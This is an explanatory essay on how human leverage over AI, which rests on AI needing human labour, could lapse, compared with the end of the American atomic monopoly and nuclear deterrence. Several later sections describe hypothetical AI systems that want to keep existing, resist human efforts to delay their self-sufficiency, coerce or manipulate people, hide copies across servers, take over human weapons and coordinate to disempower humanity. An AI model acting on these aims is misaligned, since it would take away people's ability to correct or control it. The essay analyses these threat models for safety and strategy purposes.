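# Irreversibility and unequal stakes when humanity's leverage over AI lapses

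## What leverage humans have over AI systems, and what its lapse would mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are software that runs on chips in data centers. People mine the materials for those chips, manufacture the chips, wire the data centers, run the power stations and replace whatever breaks. If all these people stopped working, the AI systems would eventually stop too. This gives humans leverage, the ability to influence a party by threatening to withhold something it needs.

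Human leverage over AI systems may not last, because companies are trying to automate much of the work it depends on. The dependence window is the period in which AI systems cannot maintain or reproduce themselves without human labour. The lapse is the end of that window, whether sudden or gradual. The window's value depends on whether humans could recover their leverage after a lapse, and on whether they could bear the consequences of using it before one.

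### What AI systems need from people

In *Self-sufficient AI*, a January post for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes the steps AI systems would have to take over to make more of their own hardware. They would have to mine high-purity quartz at a few specialised sites, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build giant buildings to house the chips and power sources to run them. People do or supervise all of these steps today.

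Chipmaking is the hardest part of the AI supply chain to replace. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a series of stages that cannot substitute for one another, several of them controlled by very few firms. The Dutch firm ASML has a unique position in extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuit patterns. TSMC, in Taiwan, is central to making and packaging advanced chips, and a small group of Korean and American firms supplies the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them. A stoppage at any one of these would hold up the rest. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) adds rare minerals, energy systems and the specialised technical labour that keeps everything running, and notes that these parts are spread across many jurisdictions.

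AI systems also depend on people to build and run data centres. *The Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026), in the consultancy magazine ThinkSet, reports that a severe shortage of electricians, plumbers and heating and cooling technicians is delaying data-centre construction in the United States. Once sites are finished, Fierce Network's *AI data center boom exposes labor crunch* reports, demand is growing fastest for staff who look after cooling and power distribution and for technicians who rack, cable and maintain the computers. Deloitte found that data centres are also advertising for more power plant operators, since many sites have their own power equipment to manage. In the Uptime Institute (2026) survey of data-centre operators, more than half of respondents had trouble finding qualified candidates.

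Consultancies and trade bodies have an interest in labour shortages, so their exact figures deserve some caution. But wealthy operators with strong reasons to automate are bidding against each other for electricians, which they would be unlikely to do if machines could do the job. AI has made some progress in diagnosing faults, though people still have to replace the parts. IEEE Spectrum reports that over 70 per cent of operators in a 2025 survey would trust AI to analyse sensor data or predict maintenance.

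### When dependence amounts to leverage

Humans have leverage over AI systems because they can stop supplying the power, chips, maintenance, construction or permission to run that those systems depend on. Dependence alone does not give suppliers leverage; they must also be able to stop supplying. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), which is about countries rather than humanity as a whole, argues that control over AI rests partly with whoever can provide power, cooling, connectivity and operational control. Millions of people in different firms and countries can each withdraw some of this support, but no single person or government can withdraw all of it.

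The other party must also have something to lose. There is no reason to bargain with a chatbot that has no stake in running tomorrow, and a strike by data-centre technicians today would put pressure on the company that owns the machines rather than on the AI. In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) describes AI in everyday use as lacking any motivation for long-term survival, and sees two ways that could change. Designers might build a system to last, for instance to explore space or to manage a power grid over many years. Or a system pursuing some other long-term goal might work out that it has to keep running to reach it, a tendency called instrumental convergence. Humans can have leverage over AI itself, as distinct from AI companies, only if it is one of these kinds of system.

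### Self-sufficient AI and Cotra's forecast

AI systems are self-sufficient if they could keep running and copying themselves indefinitely after every human died at once, starting with the chips, factories, power plants and robots already in place. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed this milestone because she found "artificial general intelligence" too vague to forecast.

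The test is demanding because survival alone would take constant repair and eventually the replacement of everything the systems run on. To grow, the systems could use software improvements to run more copies on existing chips for a while, but after that they would need new mines, factories and power plants.

The test measures deployment as well as ability. AI might be able to run a power grid through robots while humans still did the job. If those humans then died, the AI systems might not be able to build the robots before the electricity failed. Cotra considers this a merit of the definition because she expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capability exists. A longer delay would mean a later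 lapse, even if she is right about the technology.

In January 2026 she forecast that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. In a separate set of Planned Obsolescence predictions, she gave it a 2.5 per cent chance of existing by the end of 2026. She gave a 0.5 per cent chance to an "unrecoverable loss of control" by then, which she defined as an AI population that answers to no human or organisation and could withstand even a highly coordinated US military effort to destroy it or rein it in. Even if every such loss of control involved self-sufficient AI, it would occur in only a fifth of the cases in which she expects self-sufficiency by that date. A lapse removes one means of correcting AI systems, but it doesn't determine whether they will do anything that needs correcting.

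### Lee's case for a much later date

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI and has covered robotics for years, thinks Cotra's date is far too early. The two explain their reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*. Lee's median estimate for when AI will no longer need humans is about fifty years from now. He puts the chance of this happening in the next twenty years below 10 per cent, and the chance of it never happening at 10 or 20 per cent.

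Much of Lee's case is about how hard it is to match the human body. The hand has a great many touch sensors and moves with fine control. Picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, which makes it harder for robots than dancing. Lee puts even more weight on durability and the cost of repair. A human body, given the right inputs, can work for decades in all sorts of conditions, while a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. He gives the example of Starship, whose sidewalk robots were already delivering lunches at George Mason University six years before the conversation. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a good deal since, but that hasn't happened, and Lee suspects that maintenance and thin margins are part of the reason. Once somebody has a working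 prototype with all the abilities of a human worker, he estimates it would take another ten to twenty years to reach 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

Cotra replies that today's humanoid robots are more likely to be limited by their brains than by their bodies. If so, better AI would make existing designs useful, and manufacturers could scale up production of robots they already build.

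*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of them for research or marketing, since the machines can do little useful work. The tightest constraint on making more is the supply of precision reducers, the gear units that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Present supply would cap output at roughly 500,000 humanoids a year. If robots became good enough by the end of 2027 to set off a rush of demand, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively. Dexterous hands would make the target harder to hit, because they could triple the number of reducers in each robot.

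These figures are compatible with both forecasts, and which one is right depends largely on how long robots last. The number of robots in service is roughly yearly output multiplied by working life. At 10 million a year, robots that last ten years would add up to a workforce of 100 million. If each lasted only a week, the same factories could sustain only about 190,000. Denain and Rivière count robots as they leave the factory, so their work does not settle Lee's strongest point. Their work also assumes ordinary human managers and workers throughout, and largely sets aside robots that build robots, which is where Cotra would expect the pace to pick up.

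Lee's other main argument is about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have never written down. He says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left behind the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. This is because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong otherwise. AI systems that inherited the factories would lack the same knowledge.

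Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AI on that knowledge, because automating a bottleneck in chip production is profitable. She adds that later systems may be able to learn generally enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee is unsure how strong the incentive is. He would expect chip factories to have automated most of their routine tasks by now, leaving the people who fix unexpected faults, whose expertise is the hardest to record. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, added that the profit motive is clear inside a chip factory but weaker among the thousands of obscure suppliers upstream. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robotics. She expects the automation of physical work to follow the same path as that of mental work, where developers automated chess and arithmetic one at a time, then coding, conversation and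 essay writing more or less together by training AI on a very broad range of tasks.

She also thinks very capable AI might bypass humanoid robots by directing laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves. Lee does not rule this out but thinks it could take decades. Robot production figures cannot resolve this disagreement over how fast superhuman intelligence could produce radically new technology, which accounts for part of the gap between ten years and fifty.

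Yamakawa's own estimate, more than a century without human help, is longer than either but deserves little weight. He obtained it by asking chatbots to rate the difficulty of 21 technologies, one run reversed the pattern of the others, and he warns against trusting the result too far. The Cotra and Lee forecasts are judgements too, but both forecasters say what evidence would change their minds. Lee will watch the number, cost and repairability of humanoid robots. Cotra will look for better robot hands and for machines taking over more of the tasks at TSMC and in power generation.

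### How many people an AI population needs

AI systems may depend on very few people long before they depend on none. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of humans to sustain today's AI population, but nobody seems to have counted. She would like someone to map the whole production chain, work out how many of those people could die without affecting the AIs, and track that number over time.

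The number of workers AI systems need determines who could undercut a withdrawal of support. If they need tens of millions with the right skills in the right places, keeping the systems running against general opposition would take something like the workforce of a whole country. If they need only thousands or hundreds, Cotra points out, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors would be enough. Everyone else would then have almost no leverage, although the dependence window would still be open by the strict definition.

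Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon the number could fall that low. Cotra asked Lee to picture a civilisation with millions of robots and only a few thousand unskilled humans, who would wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's instructions. Lee accepts the general idea and thinks it could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he thinks it would take far more than a few thousand people. He points out that fibre-optic cables run through crawl spaces and up telephone poles, and that if a resource comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there when the robot gets stuck. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs and hire people for the rest, which would still add up to a large number of people worldwide. His first guess for such a society was tens of millions, though he later said he did not know whether the total would be millions,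 tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

AI's dependence on humans can also shrink in a way that a headcount doesn't measure. In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra grades automation by how much output would fall if the humans left. In every major sector so far, it would fall to zero. She uses "adequacy" for the point where machines could barely keep going by themselves, and "supremacy" for the point where output would rise if the humans left, as it already would in chess. Between the two, humans could no longer stop the AI population by leaving, but they could still greatly reduce its production. Some leverage might therefore outlast the lapse in a weaker form, until AI reached supremacy.

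The lapse may also be hard to notice. Cotra doubts that anyone could easily tell when AI becomes adequate at AI research, because nobody would hand over the work as soon as AI could barely do it. Before self-sufficiency, too, she expects an ambiguous period in which robots are everywhere, AI does most of the research, and a few humans still do work whose importance is hard to judge. A policy that takes effect only when there is a clear sign that humans are losing their leverage might therefore never take effect.

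Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while they still depended on humans for key physical tasks, and that they could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lacked. Human rulers have always depended on the labour of the people they ruled. On her account, the dependence does rule out an AI population that kills every human and survives. It therefore gives humans real protection against extinction, but much weaker protection against disempowerment, the loss of meaningful influence over their own future.

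### Holding the window open

Yamakawa (2024) suggests that during the transition, humans could use their physical capabilities as a bargaining chip, doing manual work in exchange for knowledge from AI that improves their lives. Both sides would gain. He also suggests that humanity might then keep its leverage for longer by delaying the technologies that would make AI self-sufficient.

Yamakawa warns that if AI systems aim to continue existing, the delay works directly against them and could harden the relationship into a conflict. A policy meant to preserve a peaceful bargain would give them a reason to escape it, or to resist while they still could. He does not estimate how likely this is. The warning applies only to systems that care about their own survival, but those are also the only systems on which the bargaining chip would work.

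Commerce is a more ordinary obstacle to delay. A reader's comment at Understanding AI proposes banning robots dexterous enough to maintain computers, so that the machines continue to depend on people. The reader concedes that the economic cost would be huge and that the ban would have to be enforceable worldwide, despite strong incentives to break it. Cotra's forecast assumes that the industry will push hard in the opposite direction.

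Whether such a delay could be worthwhile depends on two claims. One is that a lapse may be irreversible, with no realistic way to undo it, unlike the end of the American atomic monopoly, which left two powers able to deter each other. The other is that humans would hurt themselves by using their leverage even while they have it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) outlines the second claim: once finance, logistics, medicine and other essential services rely on AI, an organisation can have the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off but no workable way to do without it.

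## How the American atomic monopoly ended in mutual deterrence

For just over four years, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It tested the first in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the next month. The monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union secretly tested its own device in Kazakhstan. British and American weather aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive debris over the following days and weeks, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. Some senior officials in Washington doubted that the monopoly was over until they saw corroborating intelligence.

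The United States could no longer be sure that nobody could answer an atomic attack in kind. It still had all 170 of its bombs, the factories that made them and the aircraft to carry them, and a year later it had 299 bombs. These official figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The Soviet government published almost nothing about its own forces, so the Soviet figures below are outside estimates, taken from CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, which reprints a table by the nuclear analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen.

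| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads (estimated) | American warheads per Soviet warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 | – |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 | – |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | – |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 | – |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 60 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 | 18 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 | 17 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 | 10 |

Between 1949 and 1953, the ratio of American to Soviet weapons fell, but the American lead grew from 169 weapons to 1,049.

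### When the Soviet Union caught up

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic device four years after the United States did, which people often mistake for reaching parity. Parity is a rough balance in which neither side can impose its will by force without unacceptable losses. To reach it, the Soviet Union needed many bombs, aircraft or missiles that could reach American cities, and some confidence that enough of these weapons would survive an American attack.

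The Soviet Union gained the means to strike America about seven years after its first atomic test. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) begins its count of Soviet intercontinental forces in 1956, with 40 bombers carrying 120 weapons. It estimates that American strategic bombers could carry more than 2,100 that year. The Soviet bombers were also easy targets, because their commanders did not keep them on alert and counted on having time to launch or disperse them in a crisis.

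Missiles only gradually made the Soviet force harder to destroy. Norris and Cochran's yearly tables imply that it had about 36 warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles at the end of 1962 and about 820 at the end of 1967. In 1965, the Soviet Union still kept 142 of its 220 SS-7 and SS-8 missiles, two early types, at "soft" sites with little protection against a nearby explosion.

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, dates the start of mutual deterrence to the late 1950s in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he writes that the United States briefly had nuclear primacy before then, meaning it could destroy a rival's nuclear forces without suffering retaliation. His date is reasonable for when American leaders could no longer count on escaping retaliation.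 But the force figures suggest that the Soviet Union could not count on being able to retaliate until the second half of the 1960s, more than fifteen years after its first nuclear test.

The Soviet Union matched the American warhead count later still. In 1964 it had fewer than a fifth as many warheads as the United States. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads at the end of fiscal year 1967, according to the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Soviet total overtook the American total only in the late 1970s. The Pentagon's public estimate at the start of 1981 still had the United States ahead in long-range weapons, by 9,000 to 7,000.

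Vaynman and Williams (2005) estimate that the Soviet stockpile peaked in 1986 at over 40,700 warheads, when the United States had 23,317. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) puts the world total in the mid-1980s at more than 70,000, several thousand more than these two stockpiles combined. The difference may come from retired warheads or from a higher estimate of the Soviet stockpile. Either way, the Soviet Union took nearly thirty years to reach numerical parity.

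### What the monopoly had been worth

The end of the monopoly mattered less than it might have because the monopoly had given the United States only limited control over Soviet behaviour. The best test of that control came in June 1948, when the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and canal routes to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside Soviet-occupied Germany. The American monopoly did not prevent the blockade, and no atomic ultimatum ended it. The United States and its allies flew in food and coal for almost a year, until the Soviet government reopened the routes in May 1949.

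The American arsenal was small in 1948. Its 50 bombs had a combined yield of 1.25 megatons, less than a seventh that of a single warhead on the Titan II missiles deployed in 1963. Few aircraft could deliver them. Norris and Cochran report that on 1 December 1948 the air force had 60 bombers modified for atomic weapons: 38 B-29s, 18 B-50s and 4 B-36s. It roughly doubled that number by mid-January. An attack with this force would have killed a great many people, but it might not have stopped the Soviet army from invading Western Europe.

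The monopoly may still have helped. Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes, perhaps partly because they feared war with a nuclear power. But they also had reason to fear a conventional war with the United States, which had just helped win the Second World War, so it is impossible to work out how much difference the bomb made.

Part of the difficulty was that a threat to destroy cities is hard to believe in a dispute over access to roads and railways. A few people in the 1940s proposed a preventive war while the monopoly lasted, but the United States did not start one. The United States therefore lost a power in 1949 that it had found hard to use. This makes the episode less reassuring as a precedent, because a country can more easily absorb the loss of an advantage it had gained little from.

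### How deterrence works

Deterrence makes an attack a bad bet. Suppose a government is considering an attack on a rival. Let G be what it would gain if the attack succeeded, p the probability that the rival retaliates effectively, and D the damage that retaliation would do. On average the attack is worth G − pD. If holding back costs nothing, deterrence works when

G < p × D.

The probability p depends on whether some of the rival's weapons survive the attack, whether somebody gives the order to fire them, and whether they get through the attacker's defences. If each of these has a 90 per cent chance, p is about 73 per cent.

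A country can have a large arsenal and still fail to deter. Suppose victory is worth 100 to an attacker and its own complete destruction would be a loss of 2,000. Its rival has 1,000 bombs, as many as the attacker, but keeps them all at a few airfields. A surprise attack has a 98 per cent chance of destroying every one. If it fails, the rival destroys the attacker. The attacker's expected damage is 0.02 × 2,000 = 40, less than the gain of 100, so the attack is worth making.

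Now suppose the rival replaces its 1,000 bombs with 20 missiles on one submarine. Those missiles could destroy half of the attacker's country, a loss of 1,000, and the attacker has only a 10 per cent chance of finding the submarine in time. If the missiles get through unless the attacker finds the submarine, the expected damage is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. The attacker now loses 800 on average by attacking, so the rival is much safer even though it has only a fiftieth as many warheads.

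Strategists care so much about second-strike capability because deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation. A country has this capability if its forces would survive an attack and could still inflict unacceptable damage on the attacker. Extra warheads help only if they make retaliation more likely or more damaging, and they can't add to the damage once retaliation would already destroy the attacker. This is how the United States and the Soviet Union could deter each other in the 1960s even though the United States had several times as many warheads.

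### Why the United States could survive the loss

When the Soviet Union acquired the bomb, the United States lost its monopoly but kept its arsenal, so any Soviet attack would have met American retaliation from the first day. The American position would have been very different if the Soviet test had disabled the 170 bombs the United States already had.

The Soviet Union also had a great deal to lose. American planners knew roughly where to find its cities, its factories and its leaders, who wanted to stay alive and in power. This makes D large in the deterrence condition. No number of weapons could have deterred a rival that placed no value on anything the United States could destroy.

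Neither side could cheaply disarm the other. Pimpale explains this with the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to neutralise each weapon the other adds. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the side seeking safety from retaliation must spend ten times as much as the side threatening it. The Soviet Union did not have this protection in 1949, and for most of the following decade its safety rested partly on American restraint and on the threat that its army posed to Western Europe.

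Finally, neither country needed the other's labour to live. Soviet workers did not run American power stations or grow American food, and neither government could have brought the other down by telling its people to stop work. Because the atomic monopoly was a power to destroy things rather than to withhold them, as leverage is, its end did not disrupt the American economy or interrupt any supply that either country depended on. Whether these four conditions would hold between humans and self-sufficient AI is a separate question.

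### The near-misses

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, but they came close. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1945 when someone nearly used nuclear weapons, sometimes by accident and sometimes deliberately.

One of the most dangerous came on 27 October 1962, during the crisis over Soviet missiles in Cuba. American crews were dropping small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, apparently unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By most accounts the captain, who was out of contact with Moscow and thought that war might have begun, wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing. Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, is usually credited with talking him out of it, although accounts differ on the details. The United States had almost eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union that year,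 but this advantage did not protect it against a decision by a few exhausted men in a submarine.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported the warning as a false alarm. He was right. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

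The simple deterrence condition leaves out what went wrong in both cases, because it assumes that a government that holds back will be left in peace. If the government expects an attack, waiting has a cost too. Call the expected loss from waiting L. Deterrence now works only when

G + L < p × D.

In the earlier example, the rival's 20 missiles on a submarine could do damage of 1,000. If the other government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that those missiles are about to be fired at it, L is 500. The left side is then 600, still less than 900, so deterrence survives. If the government puts the chance above 80 per cent, striking first looks like the smaller loss. A false alarm can raise its estimate that far in minutes, even if neither side's aims have changed.

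False alarms are more dangerous when a government fears that an enemy could destroy its missiles on the ground, because that fear encourages it to plan on launching as soon as it detects an attack. Soviet leaders had some reason for this fear. Pimpale reports that in the same year as the false alarm, a secret American study found that the new MX missile might, under generous assumptions, be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. He adds that the United States could also track almost all Soviet missile submarines at the time. If so, the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate was less secure in the 1980s than the size of its arsenal suggests.

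### What the peaceful record can prove

The long absence of nuclear war is weaker evidence for the safety of deterrence than it looks. The Soviet test was 77 years ago. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in each year since then, the chance of avoiding one for the whole period would have been about 46 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, it would have been about 21 per cent. Seventy-seven years without nuclear war are therefore compatible with a risk that few people would choose to accept.

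The record is also limited because only survivors can examine it. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to cite the failure of deterrence, so anyone looking back would find an unbroken peace however high the risk had been. This argument is weaker for the many possible nuclear wars that would have left people to write about them. The absence of those wars is evidence against a very high risk of them.

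Near-misses avoid some of this difficulty because people live to describe them, but they are hard to interpret. Petrov's decision could mean that the Soviet system had a sensible human check built into it, or that the world was lucky in who was on duty. The safest conclusion is that the end of the monopoly was survivable in the one case we have, though nobody knows well how risky it was.

### Pimpale's case that AI could undermine retaliation

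Pimpale argues that mutual deterrence may not last. A country with a large lead in AI might become able to disarm a nuclear rival, and would then hold a stronger position than the one the United States lost in 1949. The attacker in his argument is a government that uses AI, so the argument concerns deterrence between states.

To disarm a rival, an attacker would have to destroy its missile silos, find and sink its submarines, and find its mobile launchers before the rival could launch on warning. The attacker would also have to intercept whatever survived and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. All of this would have to work at the same time. Pimpale's central claim is that these tasks have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold.

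Cheaper hardware would let the attacker build on a much larger scale. Radar satellites could look for submarine wakes and moving missile launchers, while satellites with lasers could detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make the attack easier for leaders to contemplate. In his longer essay, Pimpale also imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. He estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to deploy such a system.

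The cost estimate is the weakest part of the argument. Pimpale bases it partly on the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend roughly half to two-thirds of their money on research, development and administration. If AI eliminated those costs and left production costs unchanged, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would require large savings in production too. Pimpale expects some, noting that a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. But to illustrate how AI could reverse the cost-exchange ratio, he assumes a hundredfold reduction in the cost of an interceptor, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold reduction would only bring it down to $1 million, the same cost as the missile it had to stop.

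Missile defence also remains far from adequate. By Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors of the relevant kind, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at every incoming warhead, it could engage 11 warheads. Assuming each interceptor succeeded or failed independently, there would still be a 37 per cent chance that at least one warhead got through. A single Soviet-era submarine could carry more than 11 warheads.

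The Modern War Institute argues that militaries could use AI to hide as well as to search, so it would not mainly help the searching side. Swarms of underwater drones could imitate the signature of a missile submarine, and AI could insert false images into a satellite feed. On this view, hiding and finding would both speed up, and any decisive advantage might be brief and hard to recognise. Pimpale accepts that countermeasures exist and that maintaining the ability to retaliate is usually easier than defending against retaliation, but replies that the side with better AI would adapt faster.

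His reply depends on how large the lead is and how long it lasts. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months, much less than the two to five years an attacker would need. He expects leads to grow as AI contributes more to its own development and governments get better at keeping secrets. That could happen, but an attacker would also have to trust a system it could never test against a real enemy, knowing that one failure could destroy several of its cities.

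A country that saw a rival heading for primacy could build more silos, submarines and launchers, though it might pay more for each one than the rival paid to defeat it. It could sabotage the rival's AI programme, if it acted before the lead became too large. Or it could propose a treaty to limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. Pimpale doubts that the leading country would sign, since it would give up an advantage for little in return.

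The technology could increase the danger even if it does not work. Pimpale expects governments to enlarge their arsenals, shorten the time they allow for decisions and rely more on launching at the first warning if they believe a rival may soon be able to disarm them. An officer in Petrov's position would then have less time to decide that the alarm was false.

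## Whether humans and self-sufficient AI could deter or bargain with each other

A lapse would end humans' leverage, which is a power to withhold things, but not their power to destroy things. People whom AI systems no longer needed could still have missiles, bombers and explosives. On the day after the lapse, they might be roughly where the United States was in September 1949, with their old advantage gone and their weapons intact.

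The United States could accept that position because it kept an arsenal, its rival had a great deal to lose, neither side could easily disarm the other, and neither needed the other's labour. All of these conditions would be harder to meet against self-sufficient AI.

### What humans could still destroy

AI systems run on large, stationary machines. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for how governments should handle very capable AI, points out that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. An attacker could also target the cooling systems or nearby power plants. Burying a leading data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. Power grids are fragile too, because a burnt-out transformer can take years to replace.

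These are weaknesses of projects that people run today, and self-sufficient AI could repair a lot of damage. But Cotra's definition lets an AI population start with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that already exist, so the population could meet it without being able to rebuild from nothing. If only a handful of plants made lithography machines or advanced chips, destroying them might cause the AI systems to gradually shut down as their hardware wore out. The threat of such an attack is probably the best deterrent humans would have, and it would work best soon after the lapse, while AI-run industry was still small and concentrated.

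Humans' threat to destroy the AI systems' industry would weaken as that industry grew. Suppose the industry has 40 sites and humans have 20 missiles, each certain to destroy one site. The missiles can destroy half the industry. If the number of sites doubles every year, there will be 1,280 after five years, and the same missiles can destroy less than 2 per cent of them. Humans would then need 640 missiles to threaten half the industry.

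A threat to retaliate after an AI takeover is less believable if a surviving human has to carry it out. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) raises the possibility of a "dead hand", a system that would destroy resources valuable to AI systems if they ever took over. The name comes from a Russian system that could launch nuclear weapons even after an attack had killed the country's leaders. A dead hand would have to run on equipment that the AI systems couldn't reach, and a false alarm could lead it to destroy power stations and factories that humans depend on.

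### Threatening something that can be copied

A dictator can be threatened with death because he has only one body, but an AI system can have many copies, and destroying one leaves the others running. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes a hypothetical hostile AI population spread across several headquarters. Some might be underground, and others might be ordinary company servers whose owners think they are being used as normal. Humans could not target sites they didn't know about, and attacking known sites might mean attacking their own cities.

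Most of the threats humans usually make against each other would have no target if made against AI systems. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein notes that these systems may have no civilians, hostages or cities, and that biological and chemical weapons may not harm them.

Copies still need hardware to run, though. A system stored only as a file cannot do anything, so humans who destroyed enough chips could stop an AI population from pursuing its aims without deleting it. How much this would matter to the AI systems depends on what they want. A system that wants to finish a project this year would lose a great deal if its data centres were destroyed, but for one planning for the next million years, a twenty-year interruption would take up 0.002 per cent of that time.

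Such a patient system would have much more to fear from humans using the interruption to regain control for good. It might therefore avoid a war it could lose, but for the same reason it would want to make sure that humans could not win one later. American planners could assume that Soviet leaders wanted to stay alive and in power, but nobody can yet make an equally safe assumption about the aims of future AI systems.

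### Human weapons that depend on AI

Armed forces that used AI to protect, command and guide their weapons could lose all three functions at once, and with them the ability to retaliate. If the software has a 50 per cent chance of failing them in a conflict with AI, their chance of retaliating is at most 50 per cent, however many missiles they have.

Governments will find it hard to avoid this dependence. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to rely on automated defence because any force without it would be outmatched. Cold Takes describes how AI systems might then take control of human weapons. These systems could greatly outnumber the people working on computer security and might be able to coordinate with the AI systems helping those people.

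A government could keep some of its weapons away from AI. A submarine with a human crew, whose officers check launch orders by hand, would be hard to subvert from a distance. Its commanders would still have to know that an attack was under way, and AI could help to deceive them. There might also be no obvious attack, because AI systems could gradually acquire property, money and allies without taking any step that seemed to justify firing a missile. The American atomic monopoly was of little use against the blockade of Berlin for much the same reason.

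### A balance that would keep shifting

The Soviet Union moved towards parity with the United States because its scientists and factories could do what American ones had done. Humans who fell behind AI would be trying to catch up with something that could improve its own design. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

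The number of AI systems could matter as much as their intelligence. Cold Takes uses an older report by Cotra to estimate that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, equivalent to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The estimate depends on guesses about how much computing power training would take, but it illustrates how AI systems no cleverer than humans could come to outnumber them. If those systems also designed and built weapons more cheaply than humans could, disarming humans would keep getting easier.

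Many people expect a balance of power in which nobody can dominate, because humans would have AI systems of their own. Cold Takes argues that this balance would not help if AI systems everywhere had different goals from humans and were willing to work together, though that is a large assumption. Goldstein cites the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who can hold off a mob of twenty if its members cannot coordinate. He suggests that developers should build AI systems that think in very different ways, to make it harder for them to coordinate. Humans might then side with some systems against others, although they would be relying on their allies' goodwill.

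Better defences could also help deter an attack by making it less likely to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues are pessimistic about such defences. A cure for an engineered disease takes much longer to develop than the disease takes to spread, and power and water systems often run for years on software with known flaws. Governments could fix some of these weaknesses with enough money and time, and they would benefit even if no AI system ever attacked. But humans would have to keep strengthening their defences as long as AI systems kept finding new ways through them.

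### Deterrence while AI still needs people

After a full lapse, AI systems would no longer need human workers, while humans might still rely on AI for medicine, food distribution and much else. AI systems could then hurt humans by stopping work, and humans could no longer do the same to them.

Mutual deterrence is more plausible under partial dependence, when AI systems are powerful but still need people to keep some of their machines running. Suppose that AI systems would gain 100 by seizing the resources humans use, but would lose 150 because the attack would kill the people who maintain the power grid. They would be worse off by 50 even if humans had no weapons. This loss would result from the attack itself, so it doesn't depend on anyone deciding to retaliate, and the AI systems couldn't intercept it. If humans also depend on AI, both sides have a reason to leave each other alone.

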